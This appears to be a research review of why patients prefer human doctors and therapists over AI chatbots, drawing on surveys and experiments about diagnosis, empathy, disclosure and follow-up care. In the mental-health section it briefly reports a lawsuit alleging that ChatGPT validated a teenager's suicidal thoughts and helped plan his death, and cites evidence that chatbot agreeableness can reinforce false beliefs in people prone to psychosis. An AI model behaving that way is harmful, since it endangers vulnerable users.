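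Some people probably don't want a doctor behind a diagnosis. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, a US experiment, 52.9 percent of respondents chose a human doctor and 47.1 percent chose an AI clinic. Some respondents read that their own doctor had told them the AI was proven more accurate than specialists, which multiplied the odds of choosing the AI by 1.48. If half of the respondents read that statement, it would have raised support for the AI from about 42 to about 52 percent, leaving people almost evenly split.

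Longoni and colleagues also found that people respond less to differences in performance when the provider is automated. A hospital that advertises a more accurate AI may therefore gain fewer patients than one that advertises a more accurate doctor.

Another experiment suggests that accuracy isn't the only cause. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* describes how 1,276 adults rated a physician who was said to use AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or whose description didn't mention AI. Even respondents who read only about administrative AI rated the physician as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic than those who read nothing about AI did. Their willingness to make an appointment was 3.32 points, compared with 3.61 when AI wasn't mentioned and 3.16 for diagnostic AI. Software that handles paperwork shouldn't make a diagnosis less accurate,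 so people may take any use of AI as a sign of what kind of doctor this is.

It is still reasonable to doubt a chatbot's accuracy. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease in which people without medical training deferred to an AI's diagnosis even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught the errors. The man with the rash would have good reason to want a clinician's opinion, even if the chatbot were right most of the time.

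### The fear of being an exception

A person can believe that an AI is right for 95 percent of patients and still expect to be among the other 5 percent. People worry that an AI will treat them as an average case and miss what sets them apart, which Longoni and colleagues call uniqueness neglect. A good overall record does little to reassure someone with this worry, because that record comes from other patients.

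In a series of experiments, Longoni and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as more unusual were more resistant to care from AI. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, and when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. The finding about care for somebody else is the most informative, because someone who simply thinks AI is inaccurate should object to it for a stranger as well, while someone who feels like an exception has less reason to.

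Uniqueness neglect explains Reis and colleagues' results less well. Their participants read advice given to other people and still rated it lower when they thought AI was involved. Perhaps the instructions led them to put themselves in the patients' place, as intended. Otherwise, something besides uniqueness neglect must have lowered the ratings.

Personalisation is also hard to test without adding human attention. In the American experiment with the AI clinic, a promise of personal care multiplied the odds of choosing the clinic by 1.27. But the promise included a 45-minute interview and staff who would listen carefully to the patient's values and goals, so some people may have chosen the clinic for its staff rather than for a more personalised algorithm.

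People can be right to worry that a chatbot doesn't account for their circumstances. Khairat, Mehraby and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, interviewed 21 survivors of breast or prostate cancer. Several pointed out that a chatbot doesn't have their medical history. One said that if a chatbot recommended eating more ginger, she would want her doctor to confirm that it didn't interact with her medicines, because the chatbot wouldn't have a record of them.

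She objects that the chatbot is missing information, which a developer can supply by connecting it to her records. Uniqueness neglect, in the stricter sense, is the belief that the AI wouldn't use such details properly even if it had them. Either concern could lead her to call her doctor, but connecting her records would resolve only the first.

### Thinking one understands the doctor

People often object that they can't see how an algorithm reaches its conclusions. Most of them can't see how a doctor does it either, but they tend to think they can. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) tested this in five experiments with 2,699 participants.

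Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants read that either a dermatologist or an algorithm would examine scans of their skin for cancer. They rated how well they understood the process, wrote out how it works, and then rated their understanding again. Having to explain the process noticeably lowered their confidence about the dermatologist but not about the algorithm, which they already knew they didn't understand.

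Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner found the same with MRI scans in *The Human Black-Box* (2022). On a seven-point scale, people rated their understanding of how a radiologist reads a scan at 4.69 and of how an algorithm reads one at 3.17. Other participants, who first had to explain the process, gave ratings of 2.94 and 2.61. Trying to explain it therefore shrank the gap from 1.52 points to 0.33.

Bonezzi and colleagues trace the illusion to projection. People imagine how they would look at a scan themselves and assume that a radiologist, being human, does something similar. To test this, they asked some participants to write about how they differed from a radiologist before rating their understanding. Once participants had to explain the process, ratings for the radiologist fell by 1.06 points without the writing exercise but by only 0.36 with it, because those who did the exercise had claimed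 less understanding to begin with. The exercise had no significant effect on the illusion about the algorithm.

The illusion matters for human validation only if it affects what people choose, and Cadario and colleagues found that it does. A short explanation of how an algorithm compares moles made people more willing to use it, without making them less willing to use a doctor. The explanation closed the gap in willingness between the two in one experiment, but only about half of it in another. People also clicked more often on a Google advertisement for a skin-cancer app when it briefly explained how the app worked, although clicking doesn't show that they would rely on the app's diagnosis.

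Patients may also have a better reason to feel that they understand their doctor. They can ask why she ruled out psoriasis and judge whether the answer makes sense, even if they don't know how she recognises it. A chatbot can answer that question too, and it talks much more like a person than the image-reading algorithms in these experiments did, so people may project their own reasoning onto it and feel that they understand it as well. If so, the illusion would explain less of people's preference for doctors over chatbots than of their preference for radiologists over image software.

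### Someone to answer for the decision

A doctor has a name, a licence and a reputation, and will usually still be there next week. If a pharmacist advises a patient to keep taking her antidepressant and the side effects get worse, she can go back and ask what to do. People may want someone they can go back to even if an AI is at least as accurate as the pharmacist. Whether anyone would be legally liable is a separate question.

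There is little direct evidence for this motive. Alves, Alhussein and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, held workshops that included 11 people with Parkinson's disease and six health professionals, and human review emerged as one of the main concerns. But the organisers had put human autonomy and AI decision-making on the agenda, so someone was likely to raise it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* argues that a responsible professional must remain identifiable when advice calls for clinical judgment, but this is a view about how care should work, and patients may not share it.

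The label experiments offer some indirect evidence. Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 of their panel members to rank five ways of disclosing AI's role. The most popular, which 33 percent put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." It names a doctor as the author and gives AI a supporting role. Most of the members, however, put one of the other four options first.

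Reis and colleagues' result for the joint label seems to count against the motive. A licensed doctor who revises a chatbot's reply presumably takes some responsibility for it, yet the doctor's involvement did not improve the ratings. But in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues, resistance disappeared when AI supported a human's decision. Both results make sense if people care more about whether a doctor made the decision than about whether one took part. Reis and colleagues mention another study that fits this reading, in which people trusted a human and an AI together significantly more after being assured that humans would remain the decision-makers.

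If that is right, the common form of validation, in which the AI drafts and the clinician corrects, may reassure people less than its safety warrants. Bonezzi, in a summary from NYU Stern, recommends enlisting physicians to verify and endorse an AI provider's recommendations. The joint label suggests that patients may need to hear more than that, for instance that the doctor reached the diagnosis and used AI along the way, though a hospital could honestly say this only if it were true.

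In the existing experiments, people who see an answer labeled as a doctor's may imagine that it is more careful, kinder or backed by someone accountable, and their ratings don't show which of these qualities they value. A better test of whether accountability matters would keep the accuracy, wording and amount of human contact the same, and vary only whether a named clinician accepts responsibility.

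### Expecting more than advice

Some people want a doctor because a visit usually leads to an examination, a prescription or a referral. If a chatbot tells a man to moisturise his arm, he has an answer but may feel that nobody has treated him.

Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied this expectation in Bangalore, India, where doctors widely overprescribe antibiotics and injections. They showed 100 adults pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a small child's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots in each pair reached the same correct diagnosis, but one followed clinical guidelines, such as recommending rest and fluids for the cold, while the other prescribed what local doctors often prescribe, such as antibiotics.

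Fifty-four percent of participants preferred the chatbot that overprescribed, choosing it for at least two of the three illnesses. That isn't significantly different from an even split, but preferences differed widely by education. Sixty-four percent of people with a degree preferred the chatbot that followed the guidelines, compared with 28 percent of people who had left education by the end of secondary school. Several participants didn't consider advice to rest a treatment. One asked why he would take time off work to see a doctor who just sent him home. Another said he would have to visit a second doctor for "some real treatment".

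The researchers then showed another 100 people the overprescribing chatbot beside one that gave the guideline advice with a sentence of explanation, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. This time 85 percent preferred the guideline advice. So the expectation of a prescription was strong, but a brief explanation could overcome it, at least among people reading about invented patients. Someone who is ill and has to be at work on Monday may be harder to persuade, as one participant said.

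This study shows that people judge medical advice partly by whether it resembles what their doctors do, and some participants found the overprescribing chatbot smarter and more human. But it compares two chatbots, so it can't show that people want a doctor because they want a prescription. The researchers also recruited everyone on a single campus and didn't vary examinations or referrals. Examinations and referrals may matter more for the man with the rash, since a doctor can check the rest of his skin.

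The results are a problem for anyone who treats patients' trust as a measure of quality, because a chatbot could win more trust by giving worse advice. A clinician who checks its answers could also feel pressure to add the antibiotic, since Raghunath and colleagues cite evidence that doctors prescribe against guidelines partly to meet what they think patients expect.

### Capability, personalisation and the case of diagnosis

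*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Jackson Lu of MIT and colleagues, proposes that people prefer AI to humans for a task when they think AI is more capable at it and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human. The researchers tested this in a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 163 earlier studies, with 82,078 participants and 93 kinds of decision. Independent raters scored each kind of decision for AI's perceived capability and the need for personalisation.

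People preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans elsewhere (d = −0.50). Positive numbers mean a preference for AI. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further, and the breakdown here excludes eight outlying results.

| AI seems more capable than humans | Task calls for personal treatment | Average preference (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | +0.27 |
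| Yes | Yes | −0.43 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 |
| No | No | −0.47 |

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives skin cancer diagnosis as an example of a task at which AI has proved at least as good as people, but where people resist it because the task feels personal. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Lu explains that people want a doctor who can see them as distinct from others. The worry that AI can't do this, known as uniqueness neglect, applies far beyond medicine.

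For tasks that call for personal treatment, the table suggests that capability makes no difference, since people resisted the more capable AI at least as much as the less capable one. Results differ in studies of diagnosis alone. Pezzo and Beckstead found a clear preference for an AI with a better record, and proof of superior accuracy made respondents more likely to choose the AI clinic. The results probably differ partly because the meta-analysis compares tasks on which raters judged AI capable in general, while those experiments told people that a particular AI was better at the specific task. Within diagnosis, then, people seem to weigh an AI's capability against the need for personal treatment, rather than accepting AI only when it is more capable and personal treatment is unnecessary.

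The meta-analysis isn't independent support for uniqueness neglect, because it includes the studies by Longoni and by Cadario and their colleagues. Its studies also end in 2022, so they provide little evidence about people who use ChatGPT every week. It does help to rule out emotion as an alternative explanation. When the researchers analyzed tasks by how emotional they are, instead of by how much they require personal treatment, people showed no significant aversion to capable AI on emotional tasks (d = 0.18, confidence interval −0.08 to 0.43). People's strong feelings about a diagnosis may therefore matter less than their sense that it is about them in particular.

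A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), puts average aversion to AI across many uses at d = −0.21. It concludes that this aversion is changing quickly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. It is fairly well established that people prefer doctors to AI in medicine, but how strong that preference is now remains uncertain.

### How the wish for a clinician varies with risk

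All the cancer survivors Khairat and colleagues interviewed would rather ask a clinician than a chatbot about their cancer. But they generally saw no need to consult a clinician about something minor, such as a small side effect of a procedure, and one said that whether she trusted a chatbot's reply depended on the risk to her health. The survivors were also less likely to follow up with a clinician if the chatbot gave evidence-based sources.

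Several of the proposed causes appear together in these interviews. Errors on serious questions do more harm, and the answers also tend to depend more on the person's own history and treatment. The survivors wanted to verify lifestyle changes in particular because these could affect their treatment. One man already had plenty of information, having spent a great deal of time and money on the many options he had found. He needed someone with the standing to choose, and he felt comfortable after a surgeon told him in a very short conversation which way to go.

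This sample of 21 people can't show how common these views are. All had some college education, and most were white women who had had breast cancer. Some had never used a chatbot for health questions and were imagining what they would do. Still, using risk to decide when to consult a clinician is a sensible way to ration clinicians' time, as long as patients can tell which questions are risky, and the man with the rash could not.

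### What better AI would change

More accurate AI should reduce doubts about accuracy, but only if people hear about the improvement and believe it. Access to medical records would address the survivors' complaint that a chatbot doesn't know their history. It might not persuade someone who thinks a machine can't appreciate an unusual case, though describing the care as personal seems to help. People's illusion that they understand how doctors make decisions has little to do with accuracy, and a clear explanation would probably do more to counter it than a better model. Explanation also changed most people's minds in Bangalore. For an examination or a new prescription, a patient needs a clinician or a system with the equipment and legal authority to provide it.

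Of the reasons people want a doctor, the wish for someone answerable seems the least likely to disappear as AI improves. Experiments haven't isolated this wish, so it may be weaker than people assume. It would help to know how people choose between a doctor and an AI that they firmly believe to be as accurate, as well informed about them and as able to prescribe. Longoni and colleagues' participants preferred the human when the track records were equal, but they could still have thought that the human would know them better.

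## Why people want a human in mental health support, and why some do not

People who seek mental health support often want the conversation itself, as well as advice they can trust. This gives them another reason to want a human, but it also gives some of them a reason to avoid one, because they may not be able to bear telling another person what they most need to talk about.

### What differs from a diagnosis

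In psychotherapy, the relationship is part of the treatment, whereas a patient with a rash can use a correct diagnosis even from a doctor they dislike. *Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots* (Arbanas, Periša and colleagues, 2025) cites research that links good outcomes to warmth, empathy and the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between therapist and client. For *A Conditional Companion* (2026), Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health diagnoses and used chatbots for support. One woman called talking to the AI superficial because, she said, a therapist who sees her regularly comes to understand her and puts the pieces together. Even a perfectly accurate chatbot could lack much of what she goes to therapy for.

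Unlike a rash, a mental health condition can also impair the judgement a person needs to use advice about it. Depression, for example, can convince someone that nothing will help. One of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees worried that a suicidal person might lack the insight to accept that they need help. The researchers also cite evidence that chatbots' tendency to agree with users can reinforce false beliefs in people susceptible to psychosis. Several interviewees liked being able to steer the conversation, for instance by rejecting a piece of advice and asking for another. Purohit and Heuer call this an illusion of control because a distressed person may steer away from the subject that matters, whereas a therapist is trained to judge when to stay on it.

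Danger can also grow during a single conversation. The woman who wants to stop her antidepressant might start by asking about side effects and, twenty messages later, write that her family would be better off without her. A clinician who checked individual answers could find each one reasonable and miss a decline that shows only across the whole conversation. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over prolonged interactions and helped him plan his death.

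### Chatbots write the better answer, but people prefer the therapist

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, compared therapists' answers with chatbots' answers. They took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public website where licensed therapists answer questions about matters such as depression and relationships, and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. In late 2024, 150 members of the US public each rated a therapist's answer and a chatbot's answer to three of the questions, without knowing that AI had written any of the answers. Twenty-three licensed therapists did the same.

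The public rated the chatbots' answers higher on every measure, including clarity, support and respect. The therapists generally did too, and even found the chatbots' answers more acceptable from a professional perspective. Similarly, the earlier paper *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* pools 13 studies and finds an advantage for AI in perceived empathy equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale. But those studies used only text, which leaves out a clinician's voice and face, and mostly relied on raters who weren't the patients.

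Yet 76 percent of Wang's public sample said they would rather seek help from a human therapist. About 16 percent had no preference, 9 percent moderately preferred a chatbot, and nobody strongly preferred one. The therapists were more wary than the public. Only about a quarter would recommend a chatbot even for general information about mental health, and 70 percent were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in a therapy session.

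The ratings are weak evidence of whether chatbots are safe or helpful. The researchers checked that none of the answers contained harmful content, so the ratings don't cover the worst answers a chatbot can give. The therapists were also writing short replies to strangers on a message board, which is very different from their work with their own clients. Preferring a therapist also doesn't rule out using a chatbot. More than 40 percent of the public sample said they were likely to use one for their own mental health questions.

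### Why people turn down the answer they rate higher

One possible explanation is the AI label, which also lowered people's ratings of medical advice. Wang's participants saw no label while rating, but the question about whom they would turn to named the chatbot. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested the label's effect in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They found the replies with the human label more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The label mattered most when the reply expressed shared feeling and care, possibly because people accept that a machine can describe their situation accurately but doubt that it can feel for them.

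The label can't be the whole explanation, because people choose humans even though they rate the AI's replies higher when they know who wrote each one. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports this result in four studies. In the first three, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, and chose whether to read a human's reply or an AI's. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives and later received replies written for them. The table shows ratings on a seven-point scale, for the overall quality of the reply in the first study and for how heard people felt in the others.

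| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | How often participants chose the human | AI's lead in the ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 195 students | Crisis responders and other people selected for their empathy | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 148 adults, describing their own lives | Strangers recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

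The AI's lead was much smaller against the replies selected for their empathy than against the research assistants' replies, so part of its advantage in such studies comes from comparing it with weaker human replies. Participants also rated only the replies they had chosen, so anyone who always picked the human never rated the AI, and those people might have liked it least.

Other researchers have found less of an advantage for AI when people know the source. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate, perhaps because the AI's better text offset the negative effect of its label. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes readers who rated human therapy transcripts much higher than AI ones once they knew which was which. Wenger's participants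 had chosen the AI themselves, which may explain why they judged it more favorably.

Some psychologists think that people value human empathy because it takes effort, which shows that the other person cares. Wenger and colleagues found that participants felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, so this theory doesn't explain why they chose the humans.

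A simpler explanation is that rating a reply and choosing a helper are different tasks. People can find a reply warm and clear without wanting a relationship with its author. In a further experiment by Rubin's co-author Anat Perry, described in Nautilus, 40 percent of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human's reply to an emotional experience instead of getting a chatbot's at once. Those who chose the human wanted someone who could truly understand them. Most people did not choose to wait, however, and it is easy to agree to a long wait in an online experiment.

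How strongly people prefer a human also seems to depend on who the human is. Wenger's participants chose a stranger's written reply a little more than half the time, while three quarters of Wang's participants preferred a therapist. In October 2023, Arbanas and colleagues asked 89 outpatients in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina to put the same questions to ChatGPT, a Croatian mental health chatbot, and their own psychiatrist or pharmacist. On a five-point scale, the patients' satisfaction with what they learned about their disorder averaged 4.67 for the psychiatrist and 3.66 for each chatbot. For questions about medicines, the averages were 4.51 for the psychiatrist, 3.94 for the pharmacist and 3.45 for ChatGPT.

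The chatbots lacked their usual advantage in this study. The psychiatrists knew the patients, while the chatbots had only one conversation with each. The patients also knew whom they were rating, and people who dislike their psychiatrist are less likely to be at the clinic. The study used chatbots from 2023, so the size of the gap is out of date. The study is valuable mainly because its participants were psychiatric patients, nearly a third of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder. However, the researchers excluded inpatients, partly because the subject of AI might provoke delusions in some of them.

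### Whether a chatbot can seem judgmental

Almost half of those outpatients found it easier to ask their psychiatrist a question than to ask ChatGPT, while 12.5 percent found ChatGPT easier. People may also see a chatbot as more judgmental than a human, even though a machine's main appeal is supposed to be that it can't look down on anyone. TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental* describes an experiment, published in *MIS Quarterly*, in which Ryan Raimi of the University of Texas at Dallas and colleagues showed nearly 2,000 people messages between a therapist and an imagined client with depression. Participants who thought the therapist was a chatbot found the same messages more judgmental than did participants who thought the therapist was human.

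Raimi says people often go to a therapist just to be heard, and sympathy sounds hollow from something that has never been lonely. He suggests that chatbots admit they haven't had the user's experience and stop claiming to know how the user feels. TechTarget reports that participants "overwhelmingly" saw the chatbot as judgmental, but it gives no figures, and labels mostly had modest effects in other experiments.

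Many people who use chatbots for support nevertheless say they feel less judged by them. Both findings can be true, partly because "judgmental" has two meanings. Raimi's participants meant that the chatbot rushed to a conclusion without understanding the problem, while users who feel less judged usually mean that the chatbot won't think less of them. Raimi's participants were also reading somebody else's conversation, and people who feel judged by a chatbot probably stop using it too soon to appear in a study of its users.

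### What draws people to a chatbot

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns. Of those who used AI for support, 53.0 percent said they did so because they worried that a person would judge or misunderstand them. Fewer mentioned the cost of human help (30.7 percent) or delays in getting it (29.2 percent). The questionnaire listed more reasons to do with other people than with access, which may have skewed the results. Still, 71.3 percent of respondents were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so many had access to a professional but found some things easier to tell a chatbot.

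In Purohit and Heuer's interviews, one man was too embarrassed to raise sexual anxiety with a doctor but could discuss it with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. Another had deliberately withheld information from his therapist. He talked to ChatGPT every day while his father was being treated for cancer, because he didn't want to add his own worries to his father's. Others liked typing at their own pace, which was easier than finding the right words aloud in a session.

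Some people turned to a chatbot after human care had failed them. A woman in the middle of a family conflict learned that she might have to wait four months for professional help. A man who described his therapist as a "cold fish" found ChatGPT friendlier. For people like them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a long wait or another bad experience, rather than a good therapist who is free that evening.

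There is some experimental evidence that people open up more to machines. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025) cites an experiment in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice with no body than to a human interviewer or an agent with a visible body. It also notes conflicting results, and that much depends on whether the person believes the machine will judge them. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), users of a health-coaching system that included a diary wrote about matters they wouldn't normally have shared with other people, such as a relative's death.

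However, opening up doesn't always help. The work on third-party evaluators cites an experiment in which people benefited from a 25-minute emotional conversation whether they thought their partner was human or AI. But *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that heavy disclosure to companion chatbots may not bring the benefits it brings between people. Of the conversations where users disclosed the most, 60.8 percent involved emotional distress and 18.0 percent involved suicidal thoughts. The chatbots may not have made anyone worse, since people in distress have more to disclose, but the conversations people keep from other humans include some of the most dangerous ones.

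A chatbot also gives users some privacy by sparing them an embarrassing face-to-face conversation. But a company may store what they type, and Wang and colleagues note that these systems rarely meet the confidentiality standards of therapy. Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, interviewed 17 Americans with depression as they tried a chatbot. Some protected their privacy with private browsing, second email accounts or deliberately vague questions. Participants also wanted advice that fitted their lives, which is hard to get from a chatbot that has little information about them. For example, one woman with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, was advised to stay active.

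### The limits users set for themselves

Most of these users don't think a chatbot can replace a person. Purohit and Heuer's interviewees used chatbots for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but said they would want a human in a crisis, after a trauma or when a problem involved complicated relationships. One of Yoo's participants called the chatbot half the puzzle because it could give her information but couldn't be a friend who was worried about her.

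These limits are sensible, but people set them when they are calm. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani and Nguyen, 2025) collected testimonies from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening someone. The testimonies can't show how often this happens, but they make it risky to assume that a user who says she would phone her doctor if she became suicidal will do so at one in the morning. Purohit and Heuer excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, so their sample may also make users look more cautious than they are as a group.

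### Three different wishes for a human

People who tell a pollster that they want a human involved in mental health support may want a qualified person to check the advice, a person to understand them, or someone who will act if they are in danger. Any of these wishes could lead them to answer "a human therapist" when Wang and colleagues ask where they would seek help. In *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, Lukas (2024) surveyed 444 members of the German public and found them more open to AI in combination with specialists, but that preference could reflect any of the three wishes. The difference matters because the cheapest form of human checking is a reviewer whom the user never meets.

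Such a reviewer can satisfy the wish to have the advice checked. One of Yoo's participants once asked ChatGPT how many people with borderline personality disorder die by suicide, and it answered about 80 percent. She suspected that it had confused deaths with attempts. A psychiatrist could correct that alarming error without speaking to her, though missing details could mislead a reviewer here, as in the rash case. Lukas also points out that adding a human removes much of the speed and constant availability that lead many people to use chatbots.

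An unseen reviewer can't satisfy the wish to be understood by a person. Even if the reviewer read the conversation with sympathy, the user wouldn't know. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites a philosophical distinction between empathic wording and reciprocal recognition, in which each person acknowledges the other. Software can produce the wording, but recognition requires contact between the two people, even if only by message.

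A note saying that a clinician has reviewed the reply might not make it feel more human, either. Rubin and colleagues found that people felt less empathy and support in a supposedly human reply when they suspected that AI had helped to write it. The researchers didn't assign this suspicion at random, so people may have suspected AI partly because the reply seemed cold. But Reis and colleagues similarly found that a doctor's revisions did not improve the ratings of a chatbot's advice.

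Having a person secretly read their conversations would make things worse for some users. The man who told Copilot about his sexual anxiety could do so because no person was listening, and might have stayed silent if he had known a stranger would read it. Other users would welcome a reader. One of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees wanted ChatGPT to pass her thoughts on to her therapist, and another imagined a care provider who recommended the chatbot and could review the conversations. Both were thinking of a clinician involved in their own care, and both would have known about the review. If a service adds reviewers without asking, users could stop disclosing the things that would have alerted the reviewers to danger.

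The wish for someone who will act in a crisis depends less on knowing that person, since people accept help from ambulance crews they have never met. But the reviewer has to follow the conversation live and be able to reach the user, so checking transcripts the next day isn't enough. The 16 mental health experts whom Ajmani and Nguyen interviewed considered contact with another human essential in a crisis, so a reviewer who notices danger would have to join the conversation, phone the user or send someone to them.

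## What people do after a chatbot has answered

Most people who ask a chatbot about their mental health don't then consult a professional, although emotional support is one of the things people most often say only a human should provide. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. Of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year, 58 percent said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while 42 percent of those who had used it for mental health advice said they followed up with a mental health professional.

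### Who follows up

The first figure comes from 407 people and has a margin of error of 6 points. The second comes from 234 people and has a margin of 8. If the groups were separate, the margin for the difference between them would be √(6² + 8²) = 10 points, so chance would rarely produce a gap of 16. But the groups overlap. KFF counted 458 people who had used AI for at least one of the two purposes, so 407 + 234 − 458 = 183 had used it for both. Since those 183 are most of the mental health users, the gap probably has more to do with the subject than with the kind of person who asks about it.

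Young adults are more likely than older adults to ask AI about their health and not follow up with a professional, partly because more of them use AI. KFF found that 21 percent of adults under 30 had done this for physical health, about twice the share among older adults. For mental health, the figure was 16 percent, more than twice the share among people 50 and over. These are percentages of everyone in the age group, including people who never use AI. Among the 36 percent of adults under 30 who had asked about physical health, about 58 percent (21 ÷ 36) didn't follow up, compared with 42 percent of users of all ages. Among the 28 percent who had asked about mental health, about 57 percent (16 ÷ 28) didn't follow up, close to the 58 percent for all ages. These calculations are rough because they rest on rounded figures and small groups, but they suggest that young users are less likely than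 others to see a doctor about a physical problem and about as likely to see a professional about a mental one.

Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to use AI for mental health advice (30 percent compared with 14 percent), but insurance made no difference to its use for physical health. KFF's poll breaks down follow-up with professionals only by age, so it can't show whether uninsured or poorer users are less likely to see one afterwards. It does show that they have more trouble seeing one. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32 percent said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they turned to AI, compared with 19 percent of all users. Among users under 30, 38 percent said the lack of a regular provider or an appointment was a major reason, compared with 6 percent of those 50 and over.

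### Why a visit may not be a check

A person can see a doctor who never sees the chatbot's answer. If the man with the rash went to a clinic and didn't mention the chatbot, the doctor could still examine his arm and find the scabies. That would be better for him than having someone validate the chatbot's reply, because the doctor wouldn't be limited to what the man had photographed and typed. A later visit protects the woman with the antidepressant less. If she stops taking it tonight and sees her psychiatrist in six weeks, the visit will come after the withdrawal and perhaps after a relapse.

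Some people may also have gone to the doctor because the chatbot told them to, which is a sign of trust in the chatbot rather than doubt. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* tested how well language models judge the urgency of written cases, and found that 88 percent of their errors overstated the urgency. With an ordinary prompt, the models correctly identified only 13.4 percent of the cases where people could safely look after themselves.

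People who don't follow up on a chatbot's answer don't necessarily trust it. They may have ignored it or asked about something trivial. Others had already seen a doctor and wanted help understanding what the doctor said. In mental health, there may be no answer to check, because some people use AI to talk through personal concerns as they might with a companion. KFF found that 9 percent of all adults had done this, which is more than half of those who used AI for mental health.

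In a survey of 5,660 adults between October and December 2025, Gallup and the nonprofit West Health asked whether AI had led people to skip a visit they would otherwise have made. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), 14 percent of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said it had, while 84 percent still saw a provider. Compared with KFF's results, this suggests that most people who don't follow up weren't going to see a doctor anyway, though the comparison is loose because the two polls cover different periods. West Health projects the 14 percent to about 14 million Americans. That looks too high, because it also estimates that about 66 million adults have used AI for health, and 14 percent of 66 million is about 9 million.

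Skipping a visit isn't always harmful. Nineteen percent of recent users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, while 11 percent said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Both figures depend on users' judgement of advice they mostly can't evaluate. For example, the man with the rash would probably have considered his skipped visit a success before the itching spread.

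The reasons people gave West Health for using AI make it hard to treat their use of it as a judgment on doctors. Forty-two percent wanted help outside normal business hours, 27 percent didn't want to pay for a visit, and 21 percent had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider. Among people earning less than $24,000 a year, 32 percent used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2 percent of those earning $180,000 or more. Many of these people might have welcomed a clinician's review if it had been free and available at the same hour. In KFF's poll, only 18 percent of users said a major reason for using AI was that they thought its information was as reliable as a provider's.

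Some people use a chatbot's answer to decide whether to consult a human at all. Davis, a ChatGPT user quoted in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), typically consults it before booking an appointment to find out "if something's serious or not". In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 29 percent of chatbot users said they used one to help decide whether to see a doctor. If the chatbot wrongly reassures them, they may skip the appointment at which a doctor might have caught the error.

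### Checking without a doctor

People can also compare a chatbot's answer with another source, but few seem to. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot for health information, 12 had cross-checked what it told them and 30 had followed its advice. With so few people, the true rate of cross-checking among similar users could be from about 11 to 30 percent.

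People cross-checked information from search engines, health websites, forums and social media more often than chatbots' answers, but they also followed it more often. They may have taken chatbots' answers less seriously and seen less need to verify something they weren't going to act on. It would be more worrying if most of the 30 people who followed a chatbot's advice hadn't checked it. The survey is from a time when far fewer people used chatbots for health.

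KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29 percent used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent in June 2024. KFF suggests that few people check what they read because most are confident they can tell true from false. But its figures on checking cover only people who get health information from social media. Of these, 36 percent usually verify it with a health professional and 35 percent with another online source. Chatbot users might check more or less often.

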